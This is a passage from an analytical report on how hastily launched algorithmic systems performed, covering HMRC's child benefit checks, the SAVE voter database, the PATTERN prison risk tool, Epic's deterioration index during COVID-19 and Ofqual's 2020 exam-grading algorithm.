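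It would not have helped the other 8,829. Even without the 5,327, the proportion of suspended claimants who were eligible would have been 48 percent, well above the pilot's figure. Part of the gap may come from HMRC's decision, once the trouble started, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. But the travel data had also changed, from absences in the previous 12 months in the pilot to absences over five years in the rollout. This made the match more likely to pick up, for example, a parent who had lived abroad before the child was born. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after launch.

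HMRC should also have been more cautious about the pilot's result. It was pleased that 61 percent of its enquiries had found ineligible claimants, compared with 50 percent in its other child benefit work, and took this as support for stopping payments immediately. As in California, the hit rate was high enough to select cases for review but too low to justify stopping payments. The minister's earlier figures had made the pilot look even better. According to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, the government told Parliament that 933 of the 3,656 were eligible. The National Audit Office later counted 1,411.

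HMRC needed a cross-government board to approve the data sharing, and the board might have objected to dropping the check. When HMRC asked it in June to let the pilot become routine work, HMRC had already decided to drop the check but didn't tell the board, because it regarded the change as an internal matter. No rule required HMRC to disclose it. Final approval came in July, based on a pilot that no longer matched the scheme. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about such major changes, and it now asks departments to declare them every year.

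HMRC's slow start could have served as a second test, but when it began to scale up in mid-September, it had closed only about 240 of the roughly 2,000 enquiries it had opened in the first seven weeks. By late October it was opening more than 5,000 a week. It did not directly measure claimants' experience and had not agreed what result would make it stop. It also had never tested the form, with more than 70 questions, that it sent to claimants travelling to most European countries. HMRC learned of the problems from phone calls, MPs and newspapers.

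Time pressure is a plausible cause, though only one of several. HMRC won money for the expansion in the autumn 2024 budget, while the pilot was still running, and planned to start in April 2025. The expansion launched about four months late, and the experienced staff were still not ready. An organisation with no schedule to keep would probably have waited for them. But HMRC named staffing as the reason, and its internal auditors blamed weak management: no single senior person was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of dropping the check.

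HMRC could have kept a version of the check without waiting. In October it trained the new staff within weeks to do a simplified check, and by mid-November this had led to the automatic reinstatement of 5,327 payments. A delay would also have cost little. HMRC had assumed first-year savings of £128 million, or about £2.5 million a week, so waiting a month would have postponed roughly £10 million. Instead it had to stop opening enquiries from the end of October until March 2026, and it estimated the first rollout's savings at £60 million.

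HMRC set a higher bar for the second rollout. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and train journeys, and gave people at least a month to reply before stopping any payments. It began with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked every one.

### SAVE: from executive order to voter rolls in 58 days

The American government had even less time between decision and launch when it turned a benefits database into a tool for checking voters. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the database, called the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE. For years government agencies used it to look up the immigration status of one person at a time, usually someone applying for a benefit or a licence. On 25 March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. DHS and the Social Security Administration agreed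 to link their records on 15 May, and the expanded SAVE went live on 22 May.

States could now upload whole lists of voters and search by Social Security number, and the system covered citizens born in the United States. The weak point was the Social Security data, which may still list immigrants as foreigners years after they become citizens. New citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration about the change until they need a new card or claim a benefit.

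In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes internal DHS privacy reviews warning that shortfalls in accuracy "could cause incomplete or false results". The reviews date from July and September 2025, after the new system had launched. The agencies published the legally required notices about the system only in October and November, at least five months after the launch.

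The judge blamed haste, writing that the agencies "were scrambling to comply with an Executive Order" and had combined the records haphazardly. This is stronger evidence of urgency than either the Home Office or HMRC case offers, although her ruling rested on privacy and Social Security law, and she did not decide the separate legal claims about accuracy. The November 2026 election can't explain the speed, because the system launched more than 17 months before the vote, which was ample time for a trial in a few counties.

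A lawyer for the groups challenging SAVE told The Washington Times (2026) that there was "no extensive testing" before the rollout. He was arguing one side of a case, but DHS's published figures are weak evidence against his claim. The department reported to Congress that SAVE was 98 percent accurate in 2025, down from 99 percent the year before. That figure measures how often DHS employees reached the right answer when they checked a case by hand, so a state can't use it to work out how many people on its list of suspected noncitizens are really citizens. DHS also cut its accuracy target from 99 to 97 percent without explaining why, though it did say that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced staff to buyouts.

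The best evidence on wrong flags comes from Texas. In October 2025 the Texas Secretary of State announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters. Hutzler (2026), in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*, reports that by September 2026 the state had confirmed that at least 578, or 21 percent, were citizens. The true number may be higher, because a voter who never answers a letter may still be a citizen.

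Local results vary widely. In Denton County, 12 of 84 flagged voters (14 percent) had proved their citizenship when The Texas Tribune reported on them. Travis County reported that 65 of its 97 flagged voters had already shown proof to the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences. A study of four jurisdictions by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that at least one in five people flagged were citizens. According to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026), the center concluded that SAVE is valuable as a first screen but performs poorly as the only check of citizenship.

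SAVE's 578 known errors in Texas amount to only about one registered voter in 31,000, as its supporters can fairly point out. But noncitizens are very rare on the rolls, as fraud was for the detector described earlier, so even these few errors made up a fifth of the list of flagged voters. Whether that matters depends on what officials do with the list.

Under DHS's standard agreement, states are to contact flagged voters and ask for proof of citizenship. Texas counties wrote to the people on the list and cancelled the registrations of those who did not answer within 30 days. The Texas Tribune reported that the state had not first compared the list with the Department of Public Safety's records. The state did not ask for that comparison until 4 May 2026, and the department finished it on 16 June. The same six-week check in the autumn of 2025, a year before the election, would have cleared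 many citizens before they received a letter.

As with Robodebt and child benefit, people who were wrongly flagged had to correct the error themselves. This allows an agency to use a weak test without investigating each case. In Texas the damage is at least reversible, since voters can restore a cancelled registration by showing proof at an elections office or polling place. Officials have not yet counted how many citizens lost their registrations.

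Judge Sooknanan struck down the expanded system in June 2026, but in September the Supreme Court allowed its use to resume while the case continues. The majority held that the government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not help states with the midterms. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson gave more weight to the harm of disenfranchising even a few lawful voters. Federal law bars systematic removals from voter rolls within 90 days of a federal election, so the decision came too late for most mass purges. Five weeks before the vote, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found no removals large enough to meaningfully affect the midterms.

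### Medicaid work checks from January 2027

Another deadline falls on 1 January 2027, when American states must begin checking that many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, work or do other approved activities for 80 hours a month. Congress set the date in its 2025 budget law, which also lets the federal government give more time to states making a good-faith effort to comply. States will rely heavily on matching claimants to wage and benefit records, which can miss people with casual or self-employed work. A useful test would run the match on existing claimants, count how many people with qualifying work it misses, and publish the result before anyone loses cover. During 2027, live use should provide figures on how many people each state confirms without asking for documents, how many it removes for missing paperwork, and how many of those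 it later reinstates. If some states get extra time, researchers can also compare how much testing they did with how much was done by the states that launched in January.

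## Courts and prisons: a legal deadline, a pandemic and mass claims

Congress had written a similar deadline into law before the Medicaid one. The First Step Act, which President Trump signed on 21 December 2018, gave the Justice Department 210 days to release a system for estimating each federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. Prisoners had good reason to want the system soon, because the law tied early release to the estimate.

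The government partly shut down the next day, and most of the staff working on the law stayed at home until late January. According to the Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019), officials announced on 8 April which outside experts would develop the tool, less than 15 weeks before the deadline. The department published the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN, on 19 July, a day early. It called the tool a "good initial step" that more time, data and research could improve.

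### How points become a category

PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. Each scale adds points for youth, criminal record and misconduct in prison, and subtracts points for activities such as finishing courses. "Reoffending" means a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release, even without a conviction.

The points in this invented example come from the *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), a report by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. They apply to the men's general scale as it stood in early 2021.

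| | Aged 35 | Aged 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21 | 28 |
| Moderate criminal record | 16 | 16 |
| One minor breach of prison rules, nine months ago | 3 | 3 |
| No need for drug treatment | −9 | −9 |
| High school diploma | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 27 | 34 |
| Category | Low (9 to 30) | Medium (31 to 43) |

A prisoner's overall category is the higher of his two results. This man is low risk on the violence scale at either age, so being six years younger is enough to make him medium risk overall. He could return to low risk by completing two courses, which would take four points off his score.

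A prisoner's risk category affects both how much credit he earns and whether he can use it to leave early. Prisoners whose offences don't exclude them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments. Over 360 days of programmes, the higher rate gives 180 days of credit instead of 120.

### A large accuracy test that missed the errors

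Unlike Robodebt, PATTERN had a serious accuracy test before launch. Its developers built it from the records of 149,269 people released between 2009 and 2013, then tested it on 73,701 people released in the following two years. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. PATTERN's four scales had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80, better than most such tools used in American prisons.

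The department then took public comments and revised the tool. It dropped two items it thought worsened racial disparities and added others that reward prisoners for staying out of trouble. But a second legal deadline gave the prisons bureau 180 days from the July release to assess everyone in its custody. The Attorney General approved the revised version in January 2020, and staff began scoring prisoners with it late that month.

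Two independent consultants, hired in August 2020, found mistakes when they first looked at the data and code. The developers had counted each day of work in a prison factory as a separate completed work programme, and had given credit for joining a course when they meant to reward finishing it. Three items on the published scoring sheets had the wrong points, and one cut-off was wrong. When the consultants corrected the data and reran the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

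The accuracy test could not have revealed most of this. The records used to build the model and those used to test it contained the same coding mistakes, and a model can rank people fairly well even when some of its weights are wrong.

The consultants compared the categories of 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020 with those from a provisional corrected version. About 11 percent, or 14,170 people, changed category. Michigan Public (2022) reported that about 14,000 prisoners were in the wrong category, which slightly overstates the finding because the department never adopted the provisional version. By the corrected version's standard, 2,893 people had been rated too high and 2,585 too low at the line between low and medium risk. The department promised that by the end of February 2021 it would reassess the 1,745 people whose category changed solely because of the scoring-sheet mistakes,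 but it put off changing the weights.

Staff filling in the forms by hand caused a larger problem. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found that for more than 20 percent of people in custody (over 26,000), the category staff had recorded differed from the one a computer calculated from the same records. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

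This fault would have been easy to find before launch. If staff had scored 50 prisoners by hand and a programmer had calculated the same 50 scores, they could have expected about ten mismatches.

Direct evidence shows that the tool's developers were short of time. The National Institute of Justice says that the shutdown left the timeline "significantly truncated", and Michigan Public reports that the department rushed to finish the first version because of Congress's deadline. It is harder to show that the rush caused the errors. The mistaken points appeared in the January 2020 revision, six months after the first deadline, although the second deadline was about to expire. Programmers also make such mistakes when they are not rushed.

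The haste more plausibly explains why nobody outside the development team checked the code before the bureau used it. The First Step Act required annual reviews, which exposed the errors, but it did not require a review before launch, so Congress in effect postponed part of the evaluation until the system was in use.

### A new use in a pandemic

Two months after staff began using PATTERN, Attorney General William Barr put it to a new use as COVID-19 spread in prisons. His memo of 26 March 2020, the Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), directed the bureau to move some vulnerable prisoners to home confinement. Officials were to consider each person's age, health, crime, conduct and plans for living outside, but prisoners with "anything above a minimum score" on PATTERN would get no priority.

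The developers designed the score to predict arrests in the three years after release. Barr used it to choose which prisoners should serve part of their sentence at home, under monitoring, during an epidemic. He also set the cutoff between minimum and low risk, although the early-release rules treat those two groups alike. Hospitals likewise applied existing risk scores to patients with a new disease.

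The line excluded most prisoners, as only about 16 percent of the people in custody that November were in the minimum category. A coalition of more than 220 organisations objected within eight days, on 3 April, in a letter, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The use of the PATTERN risk assessment in prioritizing release* (2020). The same day, Barr widened eligibility to "all at-risk inmates", though the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that he still told officials in his new memo to be guided by the March factors.

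The scoring errors mattered here too. Among people still in custody in November, the corrected version would have lowered 767 people's ratings to minimum and raised 1,912 people's ratings from minimum to a higher level. The errors therefore helped more prisoners than they hurt at the cutoff for a minimum rating. These figures exclude people who had already gone home and mistakes that staff made by hand.

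In its defence, the Justice Department said the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had stopped prisoners from taking part in the programmes. It also said PATTERN was only one of several factors in home confinement decisions. The second point is weaker, because under the March memo a score above minimum was enough on its own for a prisoner to lose priority.

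Few of the people sent home committed new crimes. The Niskanen Center's *Safer smarter and cheaper* (2023), a think tank study, counts 13,204 people placed in home confinement under the emergency law. By May 2023 the Federal Bureau of Prisons had returned 521 of them to prison, mostly for drug or alcohol use or for breaking technical rules, and 22 for new crimes. A study by the bureau (2024) found that 3.6 percent of the pandemic group reoffended in the year after their home confinement ended, compared with 13 percent of others who had been in home confinement.

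That comparison makes the policy look too good, because the bureau had chosen low-risk people. The gap shrank when the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds. The results also don't show how the people the bureau turned down would have behaved. But there were only 22 returns for new crimes among 13,204 people, so officials could probably have accepted more prisoners from the low category without much danger to the public.

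A quick decision was reasonable, since a long study would have left vulnerable people in crowded prisons. But the bureau could have started moving the oldest and sickest minimum-risk prisoners while it recalculated the scores of those just above the minimum-risk cutoff. That would have been much faster than building a new tool.

### What the later reviews found

The department adopted a version with new weights in April 2022, fifteen months after publishing the errors. Attorney General Merrick Garland also moved some cut-offs so that more people would count as low risk. On the women's general scale, the medium category now started at 39 points, up from 35 in the reviewers' version.

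The latest revalidation is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. Over three years the AUC was between 0.745 and 0.776, a little below the launch figures but still good. Among men on the general scale, 10 percent of those at minimum risk reoffended, 31 percent at low, 59 percent at medium and 78 percent at high. But everyone in the sample left prison before PATTERN was in use, so the reviewers calculated the scores afterwards from records. This tested the formula but not the scores that staff wrote down by hand in 2020.

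The errors fall unevenly by race. The figures below are for men on the general scale.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men who did not reoffend but had a medium or high rating | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| Share of men who reoffended but had a minimum or low rating | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |

Some of this gap is unavoidable as long as the tool predicts arrests, because no score can equalise every kind of error between two groups with different arrest rates. A fairer comparison is between men with the same score. Among them, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, so PATTERN exaggerates Black men's risk. The violence scale, however, understates their risk, since Black men were about 5 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to face a new arrest for violence.

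The exaggeration on the general scale has grown. The reviewers found no statistically significant difference between Black and white men with the same score among those released in 2014 and 2015. The gap was 2 points for men released in 2016, 3 points for 2017 and 6.6 points for 2019. Even a thorough test before launch would have missed most of this increase.

When the new version came out, the department said the tool would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial disparities (Michigan Public, 2022). Melissa Hamilton, a law professor, argued in the same story that a tool based on criminal history and prison discipline will almost inevitably have such disparities unless its makers correct for bias in policing and prosecution. The department has worried that using race in the formula to make that correction could be illegal (WYSU, 2022). In 2023 the prisons bureau began working with the University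 of California, Berkeley, on a way to measure new convictions instead of arrests. That might help if police arrest innocent Black people more often, but the 2024 review did not say when the data would be available.

The annual reviews may also have lapsed. As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, showed no PATTERN revalidation after August 2024. GAO, Congress's auditor, says the department's separate duty to report to Congress on the Act expired in 2025.

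### Diesel cars, delayed flights and witness testimony

German courts have used software to handle backlogs of nearly identical cases. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, car owners filed thousands of similar suits, and more than 10,000 diesel appeals piled up at the higher regional court in Stuttgart. Judges had to read long filings just to learn which engine and which legal arguments a case involved. OLGA, an assistant that IBM developed for the court, extracts these details and groups similar appeals so that a judge can handle them together.

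Frauke, another IBM assistant, does a similar job for claims against airlines at Frankfurt's local court, which receives at least 10,000 such claims a year. It picks out facts such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and suggests standard paragraphs for the judgment. The judge decides the case and can change the text.

Both tools began as prototypes at a single court, where judges could compare the extracted facts with the files. IBM, which supplies OLGA, has estimated that it could cut the time spent on a case by more than half. A court would also need to know how often the software puts a case in the wrong group or misreads a delay.

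Still, it is reasonable to ask for less evidence for Frauke than for PATTERN. Under European law, compensation for a delayed flight is usually between €250 and €600. If Frauke reads a delay of three hours and ten minutes as two hours and ten minutes, the passenger may lose that money, but her lawyer knows how late the plane was and can object. A prisoner whose score is wrong may lose months of freedom, and he has no filing from an opposing party to check the score against. A busy judge accepting a suggested paragraph without checking it is the main danger in Frankfurt, because many of these claims are too small to appeal without the court's permission.

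To speed up trials, the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, ordered the state's trial courts to start recording witness testimony with Adalat AI, a speech-to-text tool, in November 2025. The court's AI policy, issued that July, forbids judges from using AI tools to reach findings or decide cases.

A transcript can nevertheless shape a decision, especially on appeal, where the judges never heard the witness. If the software drops the word "not" from an answer and nobody notices, the record will state the opposite of what the witness said. A useful trial would compare the tool's transcripts with careful human ones from the same hearings and count the errors that change the meaning, separately for each language. Press reports of the order gave no such figures.

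## Crises: hospital risk scores and exam grades in 2020

While the Justice Department was using PATTERN to decide which prisoners could spend the epidemic at home, American hospitals were also putting an existing risk score to a new use. The Epic Deterioration Index is part of the patient-records software sold by Epic, one of the largest vendors in that market. Hospitals had installed it to identify patients who were getting worse for any reason. In spring 2020, dozens of hospitals began using it for patients with COVID-19, a disease that could become life-threatening within hours and that their doctors had barely seen.

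### A score every fifteen minutes

The index runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. It uses age, vital signs such as pulse and oxygen level, blood tests and nurses' assessments. A higher score means the patient is more likely to die or need an emergency team, resuscitation or intensive care within the next 12 to 38 hours. Epic developed the index from the records of three health organisations between 2012 and 2016, so none of the patients in them had COVID-19.

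The index's formula is a trade secret. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* that when the pandemic began, no peer-reviewed paper had shown that the index worked for any group of patients. Many hospitals had therefore adopted it before there was any urgency, with little more than Epic's assurances to go on.

The pandemic then shortened the checks that careful hospitals did for themselves. A hospital would normally test such a tool on hundreds of its own patients and adjust it before changing how staff work. *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (Ross, 2020), a report for the health news site STAT, found that some hospitals compressed a process that often takes months or years into a couple of weeks. Others that already had the index simply applied it to COVID-19 patients.

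Parkview Health, a group of nine hospitals in Indiana and Ohio, reviewed nearly 100 cases and found that 75 percent of patients who scored between 38 and 55 eventually went to intensive care. Its doctors began using that range to help decide whom to watch closely and whom to move to a larger hospital. Mark Pierce, the doctor in charge of its information systems, admitted that nobody had enough cases for a statistically valid test. If 20 of the patients had scores in that range, for example, the true figure could have been from about 51 to 91 percent.

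Stanford was more cautious. *Stanford launches an accelerated test of AI to help care for Covid-19* (2020) reports that Stanford had been testing the index on general patients before the pandemic and switched to COVID-19 patients, but that its main hospital had only 19 confirmed cases at the end of March. More than three weeks later, it still had too few cases to finish the test.

### What the Michigan study found

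The University of Michigan had more patients, and its hospital had been calculating the index in the background since late 2018 without using it in any treatment protocol. Researchers could therefore test it without causing delays. Singh and colleagues studied 392 hospital stays by 369 adults with COVID-19, all admitted to ordinary wards between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 of those stays (26 percent), the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died.

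The index ranked patients fairly well. Its AUC, the measure PATTERN's developers also used, was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.74 to 0.84).

A nurse needs to know which score should make her call a doctor, so the researchers chose a threshold of 68.8 with advice from the intensive care doctors on the team. Patients reached it in 14 percent of stays, or about 55, and 74 percent of those patients deteriorated, a high positive predictive value for a warning system. But the threshold caught only 39 percent of all the patients who deteriorated (its sensitivity). More than 60 of those 103 patients did not reach it beforehand. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms, and Singh and colleagues found no setting that did well on both counts.

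They also looked for patients who could safely be moved to less intensive care, such as a field hospital. Of the 286 patients who were still on the ward after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated, 55 later did. Among those whose score had never gone above 37.9, one in ten deteriorated. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this low-risk group, but its other figures imply about 50 people, of whom about five deteriorated. The AUC for this task was only 0.65.

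A doctor could therefore treat a very high score as a good reason to look at a patient again and check that an intensive care bed was free. The median warning came 24 hours ahead, but a quarter came less than an hour and a half ahead. The lack of a high score was not reassuring, and a low score alone was not enough to justify sending someone to a field hospital. Most patients scored between the two thresholds, where the index was of little use. The score also fluctuated because it used only the latest reading of each measurement, so one normal blood pressure reading could lower a score that had been alarming 15 minutes before.

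The hospitals' hurried tests mattered most for scores in the middle range. A score of 45 was a warning sign at Parkview but close to uninformative at Michigan. One hospital may have been wrong, or the two may have had different patients and different rules for admitting people to intensive care. Either way, a hospital that used the other's threshold would have misjudged its own patients' risk.

A threshold doesn't carry over easily from one disease to another either. Cummings (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, reports that 24 percent of Michigan's COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4 percent of its ordinary ward patients in 2019. Suppose the 68.8 threshold caught 39 percent of deteriorating patients in both groups and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, roughly its rate in the COVID-19 study. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, it would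 flag about 16 deteriorating patients and 48 others. About one in four alarms would therefore be correct, compared with three in four for COVID-19 patients.

Michigan's doctors may have been using the index during the study. Singh and colleagues write that clinicians could not see it, but Ross reported in April 2020 that they were using the new thresholds on ward rounds. If they were, the results are harder to interpret. A doctor who acts on a high score may prevent the predicted event, or may move the patient to intensive care because of the score, which would make the index look right.

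### Epic's account, and the later evidence

Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), published on 22 April, quotes a doctor in Washington state who said the index was "helping save lives". Epic also said that many organisations had finished validating it. By 18 May, according to the company, 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and a study from six health systems had found it effective.

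The claim about saving lives had no support. Karandeep Singh told Ross that only a trial could settle the question, and that for now it was "unanswerable". Epic also made one of its own figures sound better than it was. At Parkview, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead in over 40 percent of the cases where a patient needed a ventilator, but it had not done so in up to 60 percent, which is close to what Michigan found.

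On accuracy, though, later research has mostly supported Epic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools studies covering 542,983 hospital stays and reports an AUC of 0.79, compared with the 0.80 Epic had reported. In Cummings's comparison, the index did slightly better on COVID-19 patients (0.80) than on other patients (0.76), but a model from the university outperformed it on both. The least favourable result comes from a Minnesota study of 13,737 patients, *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023). The index discriminated poorly at the level of whole hospital stays, and it did worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. The Michigan study had found no racial bias, but its sample was too small to rule it out.

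So the local test that many hospitals skipped would probably not have persuaded them to drop the index, but it would have changed how they used it by showing which scores were informative. The test need not have taken long, since Michigan had evaluated about 200 patients by 24 April, less than seven weeks after the first admission in its study. A hospital with 19 patients could not have done the same alone, but several could have pooled their cases, as the six health systems in Epic's study did.

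### Hundreds of new models that few hospitals used

Researchers also built new models for COVID-19, and most of these were much worse. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated their living review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, as papers came out. The first edition, in April 2020, covered 31 models and recommended none. By the 2022 update, they had assessed 606 models or validations for predicting who would catch the disease or become seriously ill, and rated only 29 at low risk of bias. In 408 cases the researchers had too few patients, and in 338 they had measured performance badly or incompletely.

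A small sample can make a model look more accurate than it is. Singh and colleagues mention a model with an AUC of 0.95, far above the Epic index's, but its developers built and tested it on 133 patients, using 75 predictors. With that many predictors, a model can fit chance patterns in a few dozen patients almost perfectly and then fail on patients at another hospital.

Software for reading chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) began with 2,212 papers, examined in detail the 62 that passed their quality screen, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of children with pneumonia as their examples of people without COVID-19, so the software could score well by telling children from adults. Others had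 used overlapping public image collections, which could put the same patient in both the training and test data.

These reviews count papers and don't measure harm to patients. A flawed model can harm patients only if it is used in their care, and most of these models probably never were. The models that hospitals did use often had no paper to review. MedCity News' *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* found hospitals using their own algorithms to predict who would test positive when swabs were scarce, and to decide whom to call first about antibody treatment. Those decisions affected patients, but there is much less public evidence on how well the algorithms worked.

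### Grades for exams that nobody sat

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had no old model to reuse. Teenagers in England take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and universities award most places on A level grades. Neither Ofqual nor the Department for Education had a plan for cancelling a whole summer of exams, according to *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025), evidence to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. On 18 March 2020, between 11.48 am and 2.35 pm, the government decided to cancel the exams, and it announced the decision at about 5 pm. The department has found no advice from its own officials that led to the decision.

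The government had now promised grades without a finished method for producing them. On 31 March Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, formally directed Ofqual to base the grades on schools' judgements, standardise them between schools and, as far as possible, keep their national spread similar to that of earlier years.

For each subject, Ofqual asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students from best to worst. It trusted the rankings more because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their marks. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) describes how Ofqual's algorithm used the grades and rankings.

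For A levels, the algorithm started with the grades the school's students had earned in that subject over the previous three years. It then checked whether the 2020 class had done better or worse in earlier exams than those students, and raised or lowered the grades accordingly. Finally, it assigned the grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. In large enough classes, it did not use the grades teachers had predicted.

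Suppose a school has 20 students in A level chemistry. Based on GCSE results, the national pattern would predict A grades for 25 percent of the school's past students and 30 percent of this year's, so the algorithm adds five percentage points to the school's usual share of As. The same comparison lowers its share of Ds by five points.

| Grade | School's past share | Share this year | Students who get it |
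|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A | 10% | 15% | 3 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 6 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 8 |
| D | 20% | 15% | 3 |

The student in fourth place gets a B even if her teachers are sure she would have earned an A. The student in first place can't get an A*, however brilliant he is, because nobody at his school got one in the past three years. Three students also have to get Ds.

This method is unreliable for small classes. If a school has had four students of Italian in three years, their grades are almost no help in predicting the fifth student's. Where a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, counting both past and present, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' predicted grades, and for the smallest classes it relied on them. This was statistically sound, but teachers' predictions were generous, so students in small classes, which are more common in private schools,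 tended to get higher grades.

### The tests on 2019 data

Ofqual tested its algorithm more thoroughly than most of the public bodies described so far tested theirs. In April and May, Ofqual and the exam boards used each of 11 candidate methods to predict the 2019 results from earlier years, then compared the predictions with students' actual grades. The method Ofqual chose was among the most accurate and was the easiest to run in four exam boards at once. Ofqual also checked whether the method's errors were related to students' sex, ethnicity or poverty and found only very small effects.

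The headline result was that in 51 of 55 A level subjects, the algorithm put more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their real result. By that measure, a student who deserved a B but got a C still counts as a success, although one grade can lose her a university place. Ofqual's charts show that the algorithm gave the exact grade to fewer than 80 percent of students in every A level subject. England awarded about 719,000 A level certificates that summer, so even if only 5 percent were wrong by two grades or more, about 36,000 grades would be affected.

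The test was also easier than the real task. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. This gave the algorithm a perfect ranking, which no teacher could supply in 2020. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed the rankings were correct.

Ofqual's spring tests left out the special rule for small classes, which probably made the algorithm look less accurate than it would be in use. Leaving it out also meant that the tests could not measure how much the rule would favour schools with small classes. Ofqual later analysed the real 2020 grades by students' background and reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The figure of 51 out of 55 also excludes schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject, where the algorithm did worst.

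Ofqual defended the algorithm by comparing it with ordinary exams, which are less reliable than most people think. Two competent examiners often give the same script different marks, and the chance of a student getting the grade a senior examiner would have given was in about the same range as the algorithm's accuracy. The comparison of accuracy is fair, but a student who sits an exam can ask for her script to be marked again. In 2020 her grade depended on how other students at her school had done, and she could not appeal on the grounds that she deserved a better one, because Williamson's direction limited appeals to whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly.

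### Why it went ahead

The main alternative, accepting the teachers' grades, also had serious problems. It would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7 percent to 13.9 percent in a single year. According to Oldroyd, some schools with a normal spread of past results had submitted only A*s and As. Accepting those grades would have disadvantaged students whose teachers had been honest. Officials had also considered holding the exams in September, but thought that this would delay everyone's start at university and hurt poorer students, who were likely to lose the most from months of learning at home.

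Ofqual was also following the law and the minister's instructions. It has legal duties to keep standards steady and to promote public confidence in qualifications. Ofqual (2025) told the inquiry that these duties sometimes conflict, and that when steady standards lead to results the public dislikes, its role is to explain them.

On 16 March, before exams were cancelled, education officials warned Williamson that moderating teachers' grades would probably lower them and "may lead to a high level of challenge". A letter among the emails in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021) warned that judging students by their school's past results could build inequality into the system. According to the education magazine Tes, Williamson has since told the inquiry that the department had not understood how unfair the algorithm was. That is hard to reconcile with Oldroyd's evidence that ministers and officials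 recognised from the beginning that the method could never be completely fair to everybody.

### Withdrawn in four days

A level results came out on 13 August. About 39 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. The share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but by only 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools. Students who had lost university places protested outside the Department for Education. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm, and every student got the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

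Students could now see their own results and compare them with what their teachers had expected, but nobody had learned in those four days that the algorithm was less accurate than the spring tests had suggested. An error rate that had looked tolerable in a chart was now visible in individual cases, such as a girl who had lost her place to study medicine. Scotland had been through the same thing with its own moderated grades and had abandoned them on 11 August, which made it harder for ministers in London to keep theirs.

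The algorithm largely met the aims that the government had set. Under it, the share of A level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 points, more than in a normal year but far less than under the teachers' grades. Boris Johnson, who was prime minister in 2020, nevertheless told the inquiry in 2025 that the algorithm didn't work, the BBC reports. After it was withdrawn, at least 13.9 percent of A level grades were A*s and the students of cautious teachers lost out to those of generous ones, which Ofqual had built the algorithm to prevent.

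### One test missing, one test without a pass mark

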